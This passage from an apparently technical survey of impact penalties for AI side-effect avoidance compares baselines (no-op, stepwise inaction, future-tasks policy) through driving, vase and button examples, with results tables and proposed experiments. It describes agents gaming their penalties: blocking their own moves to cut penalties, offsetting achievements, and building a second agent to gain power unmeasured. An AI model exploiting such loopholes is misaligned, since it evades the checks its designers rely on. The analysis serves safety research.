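| Steer and spill coffee | 10 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

If only losses count, as in the example from Krakovna and colleagues, careful driving and spilling coffee both have a penalty of zero. If all changes count, as in AUP, the result is worse. The penalty is 16 for staying on the road but only 12 if the agent also spills the coffee, because a car with stained seats is slightly closer to a wreck. Using "steer" as the baseline ranks the three actions correctly.

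Naiff and Goel extend the objection to any task that needs an unbroken sequence of actions and in which a sudden interruption does harm. Comparing with inaction since the start may help, because a car that nobody has driven is still parked. But Lindner and colleagues note that if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, inaction from the start also leads to a crash.

Inaction rollouts don't help and may add another problem. A commenter replying to Armstrong in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* observes that the stepwise baseline with rollouts can repeatedly penalize the agent for turning the wheel to stay on the road. At each bend, the rollout after the turn differs from the one in which the car goes straight. The commenter calls this a general issue with inaction rollouts that still needs fixing.

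An obvious alternative to the no-op baseline is to compare the agent with a competent driver. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, but add that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties in such applications. Krakovna and colleagues propose "following the road" as the baseline, but say such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task.

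An easier option is to train a weaker policy and use its action as the reference in every state. This policy only has to drive normally, which avoids having to write down what normal driving is. The main agent would then improve on it while being penalised for departing from normal driving. However, the reference would inherit the weaker policy's faults. If that policy tends to spill coffee on sharp bends, the main agent would again face no penalty for spilling it there. The weaker policy may also behave strangely in situations it never met in training, where a safety penalty matters most.

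In this example, replacing the no-op improves the penalty, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the agent's absence is the privileged baseline. A defender of that view could answer that nobody would have put the car on the road without a driver. That answer is fair for a car that starts in a garage, but it doesn't work when the agent takes over a car already moving at full speed.

### The open door

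In the example of the agent that goes to the store, doing nothing is harmless at the start, but the stepwise baseline with rollouts still gives the agent no reason to close the door to keep the wind from breaking the vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) models this as a decision problem with six states, in which both routes to the store take three steps.

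The table shows the total penalty for each route, counting only the vase. Each step adds a penalty of 1 if the vase's fate differs from its fate in the baseline.

| Baseline | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all changes | 1 | 2 |
| Inaction since the start | 2 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for opening the door on either route. If all changes count, it receives another penalty for closing the door, because closing it saves a vase that breaks in the baseline. With the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for leaving the door open on each step that the vase lies broken.

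The problem is that the simulated agent does nothing after opening the door. Longer rollouts wouldn't help, since the rollout already reaches the moment when the vase breaks. Rolling out the agent's current policy instead, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, would help. The agent would then be penalised for opening the door only if it planned to leave the door open and let the vase break. However, the penalty would depend on the policy being trained, so it would change as the agent learns. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works.

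Krakovna gives a similar case from driving. An agent accelerates along a straight road, and a no-op then keeps the car moving at the same speed. There is a red light ahead, with a pedestrian crossing. The agent receives a penalty for the expected accident when it accelerates, and running the light then becomes the default. If the agent brakes, it will probably receive another penalty.

### Delayed effects against offsetting

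Krakovna concludes from these cases that designers face a trade-off. They want the agent to be penalised for delayed effects and to undo them where possible, but they don't want it to undo its own achievements, such as by putting a rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes all incentives to undo things, good and bad, while the inaction baseline allows both kinds.

| Baseline | Interferes with outside events? | Undoes its own task? | Has a reason to close the door? |
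|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | No |

The table assumes a task like rescuing the vase, where inaction leads to a different state from the one the agent started in.

Krakovna describes two solutions. The first, rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, still faces Lindner and colleagues' objections. The second, restarting the inaction baseline at each reward, avoids these objections, but Krakovna notes that it still needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch effects that haven't happened yet.

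The inaction baseline also makes the penalty non-Markov unless the state includes a clock, because the baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. Instead of adding a clock, a designer could pick one baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, or calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of no-ops. The second method needs a complete model of the environment, whereas ordinary inaction rollouts only need a model of what the no-op does.

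Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next τ steps and compares the result with that of τ no-ops. This is the stepwise baseline when τ = 1 and the inaction baseline when τ covers the whole episode. With a window of a few steps, the agent has a reason to close the door on its way out but not to reverse something it did a month ago, which other people may have relied on when making decisions since. Naiff and Goel think that undesirable offsetting may not be too bad when it is short-term, but the agent could still rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and put it back within a few steps. It can also ignore anything that happens after the window ends.

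Lindner and colleagues suggest separating good offsetting from bad with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. In a graph of the shopping trip, the open door comes before the goal, so the agent may close it. In the conveyor belt example, the intact vase comes after the goal of taking it off the belt, so the agent should leave it intact. The method requires the designer to have the graph and a task with a distinct goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks in which the agent earns rewards bit by bit.

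### A baseline policy for future tasks

The future-tasks method starts from a different question, which is why side effects matter at all. The answer given by Krakovna and colleagues is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, and it can't put flowers in a vase that it has broken. They therefore add a reward for remaining able to do other tasks:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × (the sum over i of F(i) × V_i(s))

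Here β sets how much future tasks matter, and F(i) is the probability that the next task is i. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. V_i(s) is the reachability of task i's goal from s, with discount factor γ. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, and is unrelated to the distance between actions above.

On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere. Suppose the world would by default move irreversibly from state 0 to state 1, but the agent could hold it in state 0. Holding it there keeps both possible future tasks, reaching state 0 and reaching state 1, achievable. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent earns more reward by doing this whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), where F(s) is the probability that the future task is to reach state s. With γ = 0.99, this condition is met if the task of reaching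 state 0 is more than 1% as likely as the task of reaching state 1.

They fix this with a baseline policy π′, which stands for the default course of action. A simulated reference agent follows π′ from the start for as many steps as the real agent has taken. Both agents then set out for the goal of the future task, and the one that arrives first waits for the other. The value of the task becomes

V_i(s, s′) = the expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

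where N and N′ are the steps that the real agent and the reference agent need. With γ = 0.9, if the reference agent needs five steps, the value is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 whether the real agent needs five steps or two. If the real agent needs seven, the value falls to 0.48. A goal that the reference agent can't reach is worth nothing whatever the real agent does. In the corridor with the belt on, an agent that idles in cell 3 loses the vase, so tasks that need a whole vase drop out, and the real agent has no reason to stand on the plate.

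This provably removes interference in a deterministic environment. The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so no policy can earn more from future tasks than π′ does. The proof doesn't require π′ to be inaction and would work equally well if π′ were "follow the road" or "push the crate", so it can't help a designer choose between them. Krakovna and colleagues say that π′ should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or effective, and that choosing it is outside the scope of their work.

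The tests used five gridworlds. In Sushi, the agent risks interfering with a dish on a moving belt. In the others, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and the agent risks breaking a vase or pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. The "reversibility" agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to return to the starting state. The exact agents compute the value of each future task, while the network agents estimate it with a small neural network. The figures are averages per episode after training.

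| Agent | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

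Adding the baseline policy made a large difference in Sushi and none in the other four environments. This makes sense because in a static environment the idle reference agent stays at the start and can reach everything the real agent still can, so the baseline policy has nothing to filter out.

These agents learned what the no-op does from their own experience, and assumed that it changes nothing in states where they hadn't tried it. The results were similar to those with an exact model of inaction, although this assumption would be dangerous when driving on a winding road.

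Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline policy from the start of the episode, and recommend this over the stepwise version because it gives the agent a reason to close the door. Running the policy from the start also prevents the real agent from influencing the reference agent's value. In a deterministic environment, γ^max(N, N′) is that value minus the loss that relative reachability would penalize. In the stepwise version, the reference agent branches off from the previous state, so the real agent can raise the reference agent's value by keeping more options open, for example by taking the sushi off the belt.

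Chance events are another difficulty. Suppose a person who walks into the room has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person from knocking it over, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when the person wouldn't have. An average over all possible outcomes doesn't distinguish these cases, so the reference agent would have to face the same chance events as the real one. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do it in the real world.

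### Environments that magnify every action

The next objection applies even where doing nothing is safe. In an environment sensitive enough to small changes, nearly every action leads to a very different world from the one that follows a no-op. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which may alter the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born.

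Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent will then either freeze or cause harm. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for its task, any movement has a penalty of 100 from chaotic changes that nobody minds, and breaking a vase adds 1. The agent will move only if the penalty weight λ is below 0.01, and at that weight breaking the vase adds less than 0.01 points to the penalty. No value of λ both lets the agent do its task and makes it careful. The problem gets worse as the agent's model of the world improves, because the agent foresees more of these chaotic changes. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem matters mainly for everyday actions such as moving, because little is lost if an action like firing a weapon always has a huge penalty.

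Choosing a different reference action wouldn't help. If every pair of actions is about 100 apart, whichever action the designer chooses has a penalty of zero and all the others have a penalty of about 100. The objection therefore applies to any comparison with a single course of events, and the no-op is only the usual example.

Describing the world more coarsely helps a little, but weather is visible in coarse descriptions too. Lindner and colleagues see more promise in Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities. Suppose it rains on 30% of days whether or not the robot moves, but any movement reshuffles which days are wet. The weather with and without the movement will then differ on 42% of days. The probability of rain is 30% in both cases, so a penalty based on probabilities is zero. If an action made a hurricane more likely, the penalty would rise. As of 2021, Lindner and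 colleagues knew of no penalty that put this idea into practice.

AUP may already get some of the benefit, since its auxiliary values are expected totals and don't record which days are wet. Turner and colleagues describe SafeLife as chaotic, yet their agents completed tasks there with fewer side effects than agents without a penalty. This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that agents in chaotic environments always freeze or do harm. But SafeLife's patterns are often stable until something touches them, so it is a much milder test than weather.

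### An agent that gives up an option it never wanted

Armstrong found a stranger problem, in which the agent's present and future preferences conflict. A robot on a grid earns 1 point the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty's one auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button. With γ = 0.9, the auxiliary value is 0.9ⁿ when the robot is n steps from the red button. The penalty for each move is the difference between the auxiliary value after the move and the value if the robot had stayed put.

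The blue button is eight steps away. On the direct route, the distance to the red button falls from seven steps to three and rises to seven again. The undiscounted penalties add up to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) = 0.50, which is more than the discounted reward of 0.9⁸ = 0.43. A 46-step detour that goes out to 30 steps from the red button and back to seven is even worse with these numbers.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for 14 turns, without using up any time. It needs to go south only to step onto the red button. Once blocked, it could at best wait next to the red button and press it on the fifteenth step, so the auxiliary value drops once, from 0.9⁷ to 0.9¹⁵, for a penalty of 0.27. From then on, it could press the red button equally soon whether it walks or waits, so it can go to the blue button without further penalty.

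| Plan | Reward | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight to the blue button | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Take the long detour | 0.01 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block "south", then go straight | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The robot would give up almost 0.16 points for the block, although it never intended to press the red button. An agent whose goals stay the same over time has no reason to give up reward for fewer options, and someone could exploit this robot by offering it such blocks in exchange for reward. Armstrong calls this dynamic inconsistency. The block works by changing what the robot could have done, which is what the penalty measures.

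The same weakness affects baselines that use the starting state or a robot that has idled since the start. In both, the red button is always seven steps away. The penalties on the direct route add up to 0.94, and the robot could avoid all of them with a restriction that kept the red button exactly seven steps away throughout.

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the problem to the auxiliary values, which are calculated on the assumption that the agent will choose the best of its available actions. A penalty based on fixed facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, wouldn't change when the robot blocked one of its own moves. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole in such penalties, where an agent that has to avoid gaining power can build a second agent to gain power instead, because the penalty measures only what the first agent can do.

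A commenter on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* questions whether a "free action" makes sense if it isn't one of the decision problem's actions. This is a reasonable complaint about the set-up, but the example still works without the free action. If blocking "south" is an ordinary action that takes one step, the reward falls to 0.9⁹ = 0.39 and the total to 0.12, which is still better than staying put. The designer could then record the block as part of the state. The robot would formally be consistent, since it would be maximizing an ordinary reward, but it would behave as before.

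### Experiments on the open objections

Most of these cases are thought experiments or have only a few states, so it isn't clear how often trained agents would run into them. Existing comparisons also tend to change the baseline and the deviation measure together, or to use a hidden score to choose the penalty weight. A useful experiment would hold the measure and the training fixed, choose the weight in a separate environment, and vary only the baseline.

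For the driving case, researchers could have a car carry a cup of coffee along a winding road and compare four baselines: the no-op, an expert-written lane-following policy, a weaker trained policy and the average over all actions. Counting spills on new roads would show whether the weaker policy can replace the expert's. If the weaker policy does well only on the roads it trained on, finding safe baselines for continuous control remains an open problem.

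Testing this trade-off requires an environment with both a vase to rescue and a door to close. Separate tests can't identify a baseline that handles both cases, because a baseline that makes the agent undo nothing passes the vase test and one that makes it undo everything passes the door test. Varying the length of Naiff and Goel's window and the delay before the wind reaches the vase would show whether any single window length works for more than one delay.

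The designers could test the objection from chaos by varying how strongly small movements affect the rest of the world. At each setting, they would look for the range of penalty weights at which the agent finishes its task without doing damage. If the objection is right, this range should shrink to nothing as the effects get stronger when the penalty compares single courses of events. Comparing probabilities answers the objection only if some weights still work at those settings.

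The simplest experiment would add "block south" to the robot's actions and count how often trained agents use it. An agent that learns by trial and error may never discover the trick. If so, the inconsistency would matter mainly for agents that plan with a good model of their environment.
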